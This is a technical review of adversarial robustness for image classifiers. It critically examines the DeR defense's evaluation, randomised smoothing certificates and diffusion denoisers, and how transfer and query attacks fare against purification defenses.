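The loss also rewards a reconstructor that matches a rotation's output but has a different derivative, which very fine ripples can achieve, as in the earlier sine example. A ripple of height 0.001 hardly changes the reconstruction loss, but it also can't change the average slope across an 8/255 budget by more than about 3%, so it offers no real protection. Training may therefore produce gradient masking, though the reconstructors could instead differ from the rotations on a larger scale, with some increase in reconstruction error.

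On 1,000 test pictures, the diversity loss lowered the measured similarity by about 0.8 on average. Without this loss, the reconstructors mostly imitate rotations. In a rotation, nearly every input pixel contributes about equally to the sum of the outputs, so the cosines probably started near 1 and ended near 0.2. A cosine of 0.2 means the gradients are close to perpendicular, but by the earlier rough estimate, two transformations would need a cosine of about −0.9. The measured gradient diversity is therefore unlikely to explain a large gain in robustness.

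### The reported results

Pang and colleagues compared DeR with several plug-ins on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. PGD took 30 steps of 2/255. The table shows the results for a ResNet-32 classifier.

| Defense | Clean | One-step attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 89.2% | 33.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy-based walk | 88.8% | 20.1% | 1.0% | – |
| DefenseTransformer | 84.0% | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |
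| Plain rotations | 89.2% | 25.5% | 0% | 4.8% |
| DeR | 86.1% | 38.3% | 19.5% | 28.2% |

DefenseTransformer is a network that chooses a transformation, such as a rotation or a shift, to offset the attack. Under PGD, DeR's accuracy was 20.1% with a VGG-11 classifier, 22.3% with WideResNet-28-10 and 35.9% with ConvMixer, so it worked to some degree with four different classifiers. Its clean accuracy was at most 3.1 points below that of plain rotations, so the reconstructors kept most of the information the classifiers need. All of these PGD accuracies are below the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for the 2017 adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

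Pang and colleagues also varied λ from 0 to 2. In most cases, accuracy under attack rose until λ reached about 1.5 and then levelled off or fell slightly, while clean accuracy fell a little. WideResNet and ConvMixer seemed to gain more from a larger λ. Pang and colleagues conclude that gradient diversity plays a significant role in the defense's robustness.

The sweep supports another explanation equally well. The attack on DeR used BPDA, which replaced the U-Nets with the two rotations on the backward pass. A larger λ pushes the U-Nets' gradients away from the gradients of these rotations. Measured accuracy would therefore rise with λ even if a larger λ only made the attack less effective.

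Athalye and colleagues say an adaptive attack should come after the defense is completely specified. Here, the designers trained the defense against the same stand-ins they later used to test it.

### Signs of an incomplete attack

The U-Nets are differentiable and the system always runs both, so DeR has nothing for BPDA to replace and no randomness for EOT to average. An attacker can compute the exact gradient of F with ordinary backpropagation. Pang and colleagues nevertheless list BPDA with EOT as the worst case for DeR and give no results with exact gradients. If they tried exact gradients and found them weaker than the rotations, that would be a sign of gradient masking.

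AutoAttack also gives implausible results. It includes two versions of PGD, so it should lower accuracy at least as much as ordinary PGD does, but with every classifier on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, DeR's accuracy was between 6.9 and 10.7 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. Plain rotations showed the same pattern with ResNet-32, where accuracy was 4.8% under AutoAttack and 0% under PGD, although a rotation has no ripples that could mask a gradient. AutoAttack was therefore probably unsuited to the whole group of tests, and the 28.2% should carry little weight.

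Another attack in the same paper, SMER, lowers DeR's accuracy further. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) describes SMER as an attack on ensembles that builds its perturbation from one model at a time and uses reinforcement learning to set each model's weight. Pang and colleagues ran it against DeR with the same rotation stand-ins.

| Classifier | PGD | AutoAttack | SMER |
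|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 19.5% | 28.2% | 9.0% |
| VGG-11 | 20.1% | 30.8% | 14.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 22.3% | 29.2% | 14.7% |

The paper presents these results as a comparison with ensembles. DeR did best on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN, EADSR, an ensemble whose members are trained to make different predictions, beat it with two of the three classifiers.

The SMER figures matter more for DeR's robustness. With ResNet-32, SMER left less than half the accuracy that PGD did at the same budget and with the same stand-ins, so PGD evidently missed some adversarial examples that it could have found. The robust accuracy with ResNet-32 is therefore at most 9.0%, not 19.5% or 28.2%. It may be lower, because some pictures that survive SMER may fail under PGD. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and counting the most effective one for each picture, which would give a single figure.

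If the system's protection comes from conflicting gradients, adding a third reconstructor should help, because three perpendicular gradients leave an attack 58% of its strength, compared with 71% for two. Pang and colleagues kept the two rotations and added a third target. The table shows the results with ResNet-32.

| Reconstructors | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rotations | 86.1% | 19.5% | 28.2% |
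| With a rotation of −5 degrees | 85.1% | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| With a shift of 15% of the width | 86.8% | 11.7% | 21.3% |
| With an enlarged central crop | 86.0% | 8.4% | 15.6% |

Across the four classifiers, all twelve combinations were less robust than the original pair under both attacks, while clean accuracy changed by less than two points. With three reconstructors, L_d contains twelve cosines instead of five, but λ stayed at 1.5, so training pushed less hard on each pair, which may partly explain the lower robustness. Pang and colleagues still count the results as support for the method because most of them beat the other plug-ins. But the results do not fit the explanation that more conflicting gradients give more protection.

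Results were also much worse on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes and 64 × 64 images. With ResNet-32, DeR had 46.7% clean accuracy but only 0.9% under PGD. Under AutoAttack it had 2.9%, compared with 2.8% for plain rotations. With the larger WideResNet, DeR had 12.4% accuracy under PGD and 5.5% under AutoAttack. WideResNet's clean accuracy was 5.4 points lower with DeR than with plain rotations, a larger loss than on CIFAR-10.

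### Did the energy-based defense run at full length?

DeR's advantage over other plug-ins depends partly on how well Pang and colleagues reproduced them. The energy-based walk is the most doubtful case. Hill and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and found 54.9% accuracy under BPDA with EOT. Pang and colleagues used the same type of classifier and also attacked with BPDA, but found 0.3% accuracy. They say they kept the published code's settings.

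A much shorter walk would explain the difference. Hill and colleagues needed 1,500 steps for their result. With ten steps, their system kept 95.9% clean accuracy but had practically 0% accuracy even against an attacker who ignored the walk. The full walk lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. In Pang and colleagues' tests, the energy-based defense had 88.5% clean accuracy with WideResNet, about the same as plain rotations, so the walk seems to have barely lowered clean accuracy.

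The reported speed also makes it hard to believe that Pang and colleagues ran complete 1,500-step walks. They report that the energy-based defense took 12.44 milliseconds to process a picture with ResNet-32, on a smaller card than Hill and colleagues used. If the walk had 1,500 steps, each would have had to finish in about 8 microseconds, including a forward and a backward pass through the energy network. Hill and colleagues needed about two and a half days on four graphics cards for one evaluation of 10,000 pictures. With up to 50 attack steps and 15 walks per step, that is roughly 10 walks per second on each card, or perhaps 50 if the time covers all five of their restarts.

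Pang and colleagues' other speed figures should also be treated with caution. According to their throughput measurements, an undefended ResNet-32 took about 4.9 milliseconds for one picture but only 3.0 milliseconds for a batch of 128, possibly because the timer stopped before the graphics card had finished. DeR certainly takes much less computation than a full energy-based walk, since it needs only two passes through a small U-Net and two through the classifier, but the exact speeds are uncertain.

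With WideResNet, DeR's 22.3% under PGD is far below Hill and colleagues' figure for the full walk. Evaluations with exact gradients have since cast doubt on that figure too, but the published comparison still does not show that DeR is more robust than the energy-based walk under BPDA. Pang and colleagues also left out diffusion purifiers, although these were the leading plug-ins by then.

### Tests that would settle the question

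The most important missing test is PGD with exact gradients through both U-Nets and the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues advise attackers to include a pre-processing step in the gradient whenever possible. In one of their cases, a defense that compresses images by keeping only their strongest frequency components had a claimed accuracy of over 75% on handwritten digits when the attacker could change 55 pixels. After they rewrote the compression to make it differentiable, a standard attack on the whole system succeeded with a median change of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended classifier.

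If the U-Nets contain fine ripples, exact gradients may fail too. An attacker could then average the gradient over copies of the picture with added random noise, strong enough to blur the ripples but weaker than the perturbation budget. The attacker could also train a smoother network to copy DeR's outputs and use it as the BPDA stand-in. Attacks that estimate the gradient from the system's outputs would be a further check, and they are easier to run because DeR has no randomness.

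Each attack should continue until extra effort stops helping. Thirty steps may be far too few, since Tramèr and colleagues needed 250 to break one ensemble. Their result for a defense based on adversarial training is more convincing. Their attack lowered its accuracy from a claimed 55% to 37%, and going to 200 steps and ten restarts lowered it by only about one more point. For a random defense, testers should also increase the number of draws. ME-Net, which drops random pixels and reconstructs the picture, kept 35% accuracy under BPDA with one draw per step but only 15% with 40.

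Testers should also compare the adaptive attack with attacks that ignore DeR, such as adversarial examples made for the bare classifier and for the plain rotations, then run through DeR. If the adaptive attack barely beats these, it is probably poorly adapted to DeR. Tramèr and colleagues saw this warning sign in Mixup Inference, which blends the input with other pictures and averages the predictions. Its accuracy was 63.4% when the attacker ignored the defense and about 57% under the designers' adaptive attack. When they computed gradients through the blending, accuracy dropped to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same classifier without the defense.

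Raising the budget is an easy way to check all of these attacks. DeR's accuracy should fall to zero well before ε reaches 0.5. If it stays high at large budgets, the attack is flawed. Reaching zero would not prove that the result at 8/255 is right, because even a weak attack can succeed when the budget is large.

Further measurements would show whether any remaining robustness comes from conflicting gradients. Testers could run DeR with only one of its reconstructors, and if it were about as robust as the pair, conflict could not be the cause. They could also measure the cosine between the gradients of L(f(t₁(x)), y) and L(f(t₂(x)), y), since an attacker uses these rather than the gradients of the reconstructors alone. If the cosines were clearly negative and accuracy held up against attacks using exact and smoothed gradients, that would be good evidence that training can produce conflict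 that protects the classifier.

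## Does adding noise and then denoising give a provable guarantee?

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack may lower it. Randomised smoothing can provide a lower bound. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If one label wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation below a certain L2 length, the certified radius, can change the result. This guarantee is called a certificate.

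### The theorem

Let f be any classifier and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + z) = c ), where z is Gaussian noise of strength σ

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, considered a picture x for which the top class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class at most p_B. They proved that g gives the same label to x + δ for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

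R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. Testers usually set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

To see why this holds, suppose an attacker moves the picture by δ. The noisy copies then form the same Gaussian cloud as before, shifted by δ. We know only that f gives the top class to a share p_A of the original cloud, so we have to allow for the f that does worst on the shifted one. That f has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, with the top class on the side that the cloud is moving away from. Cohen and colleagues show this with a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best way to tell two distributions apart. For this worst f, the top class still has a probability of

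Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

on the shifted cloud, which is above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

This argument doesn't depend on the gradient or architecture of f, and f may itself be random. Gradient masking therefore can't inflate the certified radius, and a better attack can't reduce it. A majority vote does help attackers estimate gradients more accurately, as Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) object in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, but there are no adversarial examples inside the certified radius.

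The radius is also the largest that can be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same probabilities changes its answer.

Smoothing does not make every classifier more robust. Cohen and colleagues show that a two-class linear classifier gives the same labels after smoothing. For the three-pixel classifier with weights 4, −6 and 2 and a score of 0.1, the certified radius is just the distance to the decision boundary, which is 0.1 divided by the length of the weight vector, or 0.013, whatever the value of σ. Smoothing can help a neural network because its boundary is curved, and averaging over noise can remove small pockets of wrong labels near a picture.

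### An example

Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the top class has a probability of at least 90%. The radius is then 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.3 could lower the top class's probability to 75% at worst, and one of length 0.64 could lower it to 50%.

The radius of 0.64 is larger than the average change that Carlini and Wagner needed to fool undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers. But the guarantee is much weaker when the attacker may change every pixel. If all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image change by the same amount, the L2 length of the change is 55.4 times that amount. The certificate therefore covers only 0.64/55.4, or about 2.9/255, per pixel value in the L-infinity norm. Covering the usual budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, which at σ = 0.5 would require a top-class probability of about 99.98%.

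### Estimating the probability

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify a few noisy copies, typically 100, to guess the top class.
2. Classify a much larger number of new copies, typically 100,000, and count how often that class appears.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, with a failure probability α of 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

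If the top class appears in 9,000 out of 10,000 copies, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.890 and the radius in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.61. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound is only α^(1/n), so the largest possible radius is about 1.5σ for 100 copies, 3.2σ for 10,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000.

An operator can compute the certificate on the picture that arrives, without knowing whether someone has altered it. If the alteration is smaller than the certified radius, the smoothed classifier would have given the original picture the same label. That label may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of test pictures that the system labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

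### Turning smoothing into a plug-in

Noise with σ = 0.25 or more makes images look very grainy, and ordinary classifiers do badly on them, so Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead keeps the classifier unchanged, puts a trained denoiser D in front of it, and takes the vote over f(D(x + z)). The guarantee still holds because the theorem allows any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a network.

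Unlike the denoisers in HGD and MagNet, the denoiser here only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, which has a known distribution. It doesn't need to remove the attacker's perturbation. If it removes the noise poorly, the system certifies fewer pictures, but the certificates it does issue remain valid.

On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 with smoothing but no denoiser had 4% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Adding a denoiser without changing the classifier raised this to 33%, compared with 52% for a network trained on noisy images. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25, the denoiser raised certified accuracy from 7% to 56%, close to the 59% for a network trained on noisy images.

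Salman and colleagues tried two training losses for the denoiser. One was the pixel difference between the denoised and clean pictures. The other, which they called the stability objective, was the cross-entropy between the classifier's output on the denoised picture and the label it gave the clean one. As with HGD, the loss on the classifier's output worked better, although it left strange artefacts in the pictures.

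The denoiser also worked with classifiers whose internals Salman and colleagues couldn't see. When they trained it using other classifiers, certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 was 31%, two points lower than when they had full access. They also tested denoisers with four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, and certified more of their 100 test pictures than they could without a denoiser. To save money, they sent only 100 noisy copies of each picture, which limits the certified radius to about 0.37 with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

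### A diffusion model in one step

Salman and colleagues had to train a separate denoiser for each noise level. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues instead combined an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier, without any new training.

A diffusion model expects the input √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z, whereas smoothing uses x + σz. The two differ only in scale, and they match when

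σ² = (1 − ᾱ_t) / ᾱ_t

The system picks the step t that satisfies this equation, multiplies the noisy picture by √ᾱ_t to get x_t, and runs the network once. If n(x_t, t) is the network's estimate of the noise, the denoised picture is

x̂ = ( x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n(x_t, t) ) / √ᾱ_t

A noise level of σ = 0.5 on the 0–1 pixel scale becomes σ = 1 on the diffusion model's −1 to 1 scale, which corresponds to ᾱ_t = 0.5.

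This method reached 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, using a large classifier that scores 88.6% on ordinary ImageNet images. That was 14 percentage points higher than any earlier method, including those that train the classifier for smoothing. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 76.7% at a radius of 0.25, 63.0% at 0.5 and 32.1% at 1.0.

Part of the gain came from the classifier, which had trained on a larger dataset. With a WideResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 55.7%. The denoiser also mattered. When Carlini and colleagues trained a denoiser only on noise with σ = 0.5, a classifier recognised 60.1% of the pictures it had cleaned at that noise level. With a diffusion model trained in the standard way on all noise levels, the classifier recognised 72.3%. A better denoiser raises p_A, which increases the radius for the same σ.

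Certification is slow. On CIFAR-10, the combined system processed 825 images per second on an A100 graphics card, so the 100,000 copies needed to certify one image took about two minutes. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies and report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. Taken literally, that means about four hours per certificate, or about eight minutes if the 1.5 seconds is for a whole batch.

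Labeling a picture without certifying it takes much less computation. The original ImageNet system of Cohen and colleagues, which had no denoiser, took 110 seconds to certify a picture but 0.15 seconds to label one using 100 noisy copies.

### Choosing the noise level

The radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), so doubling the noise doubles the radius only if p_A stays the same. In practice p_A falls, because noise destroys information. Suppose p_A is 0.9 at σ = 0.25, which gives a radius of 0.32. At σ = 0.5 the radius is larger only if p_A stays above 0.74. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results show the effect on accuracy.

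| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros occur because sampling 10,000 copies limits the certified radius to 3.2σ. With σ = 0.25, that limit is 0.8, however good the classifier is.

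An operator has to choose one row in advance. A system that certifies 29.5% of pictures at a radius of 2.0 has 22.8 points lower clean accuracy than one tuned for a radius of 0.5. Diffusion purifiers have a similar trade-off, but here both clean and certified accuracy are known without running an attack.

Choosing σ separately for each picture would help, since some pictures tolerate much more noise than others. But an attacker might change the choice of σ, and the theorem assumes σ is the same for the clean and the attacked picture. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that σ only has to be constant within the certified region. It uses a second smoothed network to pick σ and certifies that small perturbations can't change the choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii.

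On CIFAR-10, at radii between 0.5 and 1.0, certified accuracy was 15.6% to 20.0% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that vary σ. The second network increases computation by about 60%.

### Why DiffPure does not inherit the certificate

DiffPure's noising step takes the form the theorem requires, and the theorem allows a random base classifier, so the many random reverse steps are no obstacle in principle. Someone could run DiffPure thousands of times on a picture, count the labels and issue a certificate for the majority vote. Nie and colleagues measured the robust accuracies they reported for DiffPure by attacking it, without counting labels in this way.

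Computing time is one obstacle. Nguyen and colleagues found that one DiffPure run on an ImageNet image took 4.13 seconds on a single H100 GPU, so 10,000 runs would take more than 11 hours.

DiffPure's noise is also too weak to certify the perturbation budgets researchers test it on. At ᾱ = 0.9, σ is 0.17 on the 0–1 scale. A certificate for 8/255 on CIFAR-10 needs a radius of 1.74, more than ten times σ, so the classifier would have to pick the right class in all but about one in 10²⁵ runs. With 100,000 runs, the largest certifiable radius is about 0.64.

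Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked pictures converge as the noise grows. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee that a purified picture keeps its class.

The extra steps may also reduce p_A. Carlini and colleagues compared one-step and many-step denoising at σ = 1.0 and found that classifiers recognised the blurrier one-step images more often. Many-step denoising produced sharper images but invented some detail that belonged to another class. The fresh noise in each reverse step also destroys some of the remaining information about the original.

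Taking more denoising steps can raise accuracy. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic sampler, which adds no noise between steps. At σ = 1.0, it raised a WideResNet's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per image instead of once.

Voting can also reduce the randomness of the reverse steps. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) examines DensePure, a many-step method designed for certification. DensePure can denoise the same noisy copy several times and take a vote. Using five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. Voting helps with easy pictures but hurts with hard ones. With two classes, for example, five votes raise a 70% chance of the right label to 84% but lower a 40% chance to 32%.

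Designers who want a certificate can switch to one-step denoising, as *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) does with its purifier for speech classifiers.

### Results since 2025

Recent gains in certified accuracy have come partly from adapting the classifier to the denoiser's errors. If the diffusion model estimates the noise incorrectly, the denoised image differs from the original by σ times the error. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for noise that makes the denoised image especially hard to classify, then fine-tune the classifier on the result. They claim the best certified accuracy to date on ImageNet.

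| System | Classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Trained on noise | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues | Unchanged | 33% | 14% | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | Unchanged | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Fine-tuned | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last row comes from only 100 pictures, with a sampling error of four to five points, so the lead at a radius of 0.5 could be due to chance. The lead at 3.0 is too large for that. The last system is also no longer strictly a plug-in, because Hedayatnia and colleagues changed the classifier. When they left it unchanged, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 62%. Carlini and colleagues got a higher figure with an unchanged classifier, probably because their classifier was more than three times as large.

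On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned system had 62.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0. A radius of 1.0 covers changes of up to about 4.6/255 to each pixel value. DiffPure had 42.75% accuracy against attacks using exact gradients at a larger budget, 8/255, but that accuracy is not certified.

Two papers from 2026 focus on speed. *RRISE* trains a network to predict the vote counts, so that one pass replaces thousands of noisy evaluations. It then lowers the prediction by a safety margin, which conformal calibration sets from the errors on held-out pictures. Conformal guarantees normally hold on average over pictures like the held-out ones. This is weaker than a separate bound for each picture, and the guarantee may not cover pictures that an attacker has altered.

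*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the picture. It claims to certify pictures nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. The reliability of these certificates depends on how well the method accounts for the error in the linear approximation.

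### Limits of the guarantee

The certified radii are small for large pictures. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so an L2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of only 0.33/255 to every value, and a radius of 3.0 covers only 2/255. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger pictures tolerate more noise because their content survives it better. But if doubling the width and height allows σ to double, the guarantee per pixel stays the same, because the radius and the L2 length of a given change to every pixel both double.

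The certificate also directly covers only L2 perturbations, though it can be converted to cover other norms. Uniform or Laplace noise can give certificates for the L1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. These certificates are all of little use against an attacker who shifts or rotates the picture, since even a one-pixel shift can change many pixel values by a large amount.

A deployed system also abstains on some pictures. The ImageNet system of Cohen and colleagues abstained on 12% of pictures when it used 100 copies of each, and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can make the system abstain more often by bringing the two leading classes close to a tie. Even a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius can do this, because the certificate guarantees only that the leading class stays the same.

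Finally, each certificate has up to an α chance of being wrong, where α is usually 0.1%. *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a rival method with deterministic guarantees, argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses and that lowering α requires many more samples. The second claim seems overstated. If all 100,000 copies agree, lowering α from 0.1% to 0.0001% reduces the largest radius from 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and doubling the number of copies restores it.

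## How much protection is left when the attacker knows less?

A diffusion purifier loses much of its apparent robustness when an attacker uses exact gradients, but many attackers can't compute them because they don't know about the defense or don't have access to the system's internals.

### Attackers who don't expect a defense

Purification works well against an attacker who ignores it. Wang and colleagues tested eight purifiers, each placed in front of an ordinary ResNet-50, on 500 photographs from the 2017 Google Brain competition. PGD at ε = 4/255, computed on the classifier alone, fooled the undefended classifier every time. With DiffPure in front, the system mislabeled 6.0% of the attacked pictures and 4.8% of the same pictures without the attack, so the attack added about one percentage point. A simple filter that averages neighbouring pixels did worse, with error rates of 31.4% under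 attack and 13.0% without.

These figures measure how well each purifier undoes a perturbation made for a different system, not how many adversarial examples the defended system has. An attacker who only suspects that a purifier is in use can look for a perturbation that survives purification, without needing any more access than before.

Purifiers have the same advantage when the roles are reversed. Some people add small perturbations to their pictures before publishing them, to spoil the output of AI image editors. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,100 editing tasks on pictures protected by six such methods. Its purifier, EditorClean, rebuilds the picture with a different type of generative model from the one the protection targets. Purifying the protected pictures before editing brought the results 3 to 6 decibels closer to edits of the clean originals,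 which means that the squared error fell to between a half and a quarter of its previous value.

The result concerns the quality of edits rather than a classifier's accuracy, but the reason for it is relevant here. Whoever adds the protection must do so before publication, without knowing what processing will follow. Zhao and colleagues attribute their success largely to how poorly the perturbations transfer between models. But the protections they tested target an editing model, and a perturbation computed through a purifier may transfer much better to other purifiers.

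### From a public defense to a private one

An operator can keep a purifier's code and settings secret, but an attacker can download a similar one. Wang and colleagues tested whether a perturbation made for one purifier also gets past others. Their attack, PGDTransfer, uses a small substitute for a diffusion purifier, like Lee and Kim's surrogate process:

1. Add noise to the picture up to diffusion step 150, then remove it in three large steps with the DDIM sampler.
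2. Pass the result to the ResNet-50 and compute the cross-entropy loss, averaged over five random draws.
3. Backpropagate through the whole chain and take a PGD step of 1/255. Repeat this 40 times and keep the picture with the highest average loss.
4. Submit that picture to the other purifiers, without querying them or adjusting anything.

The attack takes 2.3 minutes per picture. The last three columns of the table give the share of pictures each system mislabeled at ε = 4/255. The BPDA attack uses the same DDIM substitute but replaces it with the identity function when computing gradients.

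| Purifier | Clean accuracy | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA with EOT | PGDTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 87.0% | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| Noise and Gaussian filter | 89.0% | 32.8% | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 89.4% | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 95.2% | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.4% | 24.8% | 48.6% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 95.4% | 5.0% | 15.8% | 58.0% |
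| DCDefense | 95.6% | 6.0% | 22.6% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 97.8% | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

The last five are diffusion purifiers. Wang and colleagues report an average transfer success of 80.4%, but that includes the undefended classifier. The average over the eight purifiers alone is 79.5%. They write that every system labeled all the test pictures correctly before the attack, but clean accuracies were 87% to 98%, so some of the errors would have occurred anyway. Correcting for this would lower the success rates by a few points for the diffusion purifiers and somewhat more for the filters.

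Transfer studies often allow ε = 16/255, at which a perturbation may spoil the picture for any classifier. Using a small budget is one of several controls for this. The strongest attack that Wang and colleagues tested between ordinary classifiers succeeded 71.9% of the time at 16/255 but only 14.3% of the time at 4/255. They also ran a targeted version against the purifiers, where the attack succeeds only if the system gives the wrong label that the attacker chose. General damage to the picture would rarely produce that label. At 16/255, the targeted attack succeeded 80.9% of the time on average over the eight purifiers, and the untargeted attack succeeded every time. At 8/255, the untargeted attack succeeded 98.7% of the time.

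The substitute doesn't have to be a close copy. When Wang and colleagues cut it from three denoising steps to one, the attack's success rate against DiffPure fell only from 63.6% to 57.6%. However, the substitute and four of the five diffusion purifiers all add noise up to step 150. An operator who chose a different noise level might be somewhat better protected, although MimicDiffusion, which starts from step 1,000, did no better than the others.

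A bigger limitation is that all the systems used the same ResNet-50, and the attacker had its weights. The experiment therefore tests an attacker who knows the classifier and guesses the type of purifier, not one who faces an entirely private system. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier doesn't make transfer inevitable, because some substitutes transferred badly even with one. But a shared classifier could still be necessary for transfer. In their own tests between ordinary classifiers, PGD perturbations made on a ResNet-50 fooled three other networks only 2.8% of the time at 4/255. The experiment included no test in which both the purifier and the classifier changed, so the success rate against a fully private system could be far below 80%.

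Keeping the classifier private does not reliably protect it either. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, plain PGD computed on an adversarially trained network fooled four ordinary classifiers between 68% and 96% of the time.

Transfer was weak when the substitute was a simple filter. Perturbations made through the mean filter fooled the system with SSNI 13.2% of the time and the system with DiffPure 7.4% of the time, close to the latter's 4.8% error rate on clean pictures. They fooled the systems with JPEG (35.8%) and MimicDiffusion (44.4%) more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak purifier lets through many kinds of change that a stronger one removes, so the attacker wastes effort on them. Transfer between four adversarially trained classifiers was also weak at 4/255, averaging 5.8%.

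To explain the transfer, the researchers mapped how each purifier responds to random noise. A pixel gets 0 if the output hardly changes, −1 if it moves in the same direction whatever the noise, and +1 otherwise. The maps of every pair of purifiers had a positive cosine similarity, which the researchers take as evidence of shared weaknesses. But unrelated maps can also have a positive similarity. If two purifiers each have +1 at a random 80% of pixels and −1 at the rest, the cosine is about 0.36. The maps also show where a purifier reacts, but not which changes would fool the classifier. The transfer rates are much stronger evidence of shared weaknesses.

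### Attackers who see only the outputs

A query attacker can estimate the gradient by comparing the system's scores on pairs of slightly different pictures:

g = u · ( F(x + μu) − F(x) ) / μ

where F is the score the attacker wants to lower, u is a random pattern and μ sets the size of the test step. Because μ is small, the two scores differ very little, and a small disturbance can hide the difference.

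Random Noise Defense, which Qin and colleagues analysed, exploits this by adding fresh Gaussian noise of strength ν to every query. If F is roughly linear near the picture, the true difference has a typical size of μ‖∇F‖, and the noise in the two queries adds an error of √2 · ν‖∇F‖. The error is therefore √2 · ν/μ times the true difference, regardless of the gradient. The table gives this ratio for ν = 0.02, about five levels on the 0–255 scale. The last two columns show how often the attacker correctly judges whether a change helps.

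| Attacker's step μ | Error relative to signal | Right, one pair of queries | Right, average of ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 28 | 51% | 54% |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 61% | 77% |
| 0.05 | 0.57 | 84% | 94% |

With the smallest step, the attacker would need about 800 repeats of each pair to make the error as small as the signal. The attacker can take a larger step instead. On CIFAR-10, noise with ν = 0.01 had almost no effect against NES, an attack of this type, when the step size μ was also 0.01. But larger steps can make the attack fail more often, because the classifier is not linear over long distances. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the share of NES attacks that failed from 5.1% to 22.8%.

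Qin and colleagues ran seven query attacks, tuning the step size and number of repeats for each. The attacks could make up to 10,000 queries per image, and most had an L-infinity budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). Because an attacker can choose the method, the most useful figure is the failure rate of the attack that failed least often.

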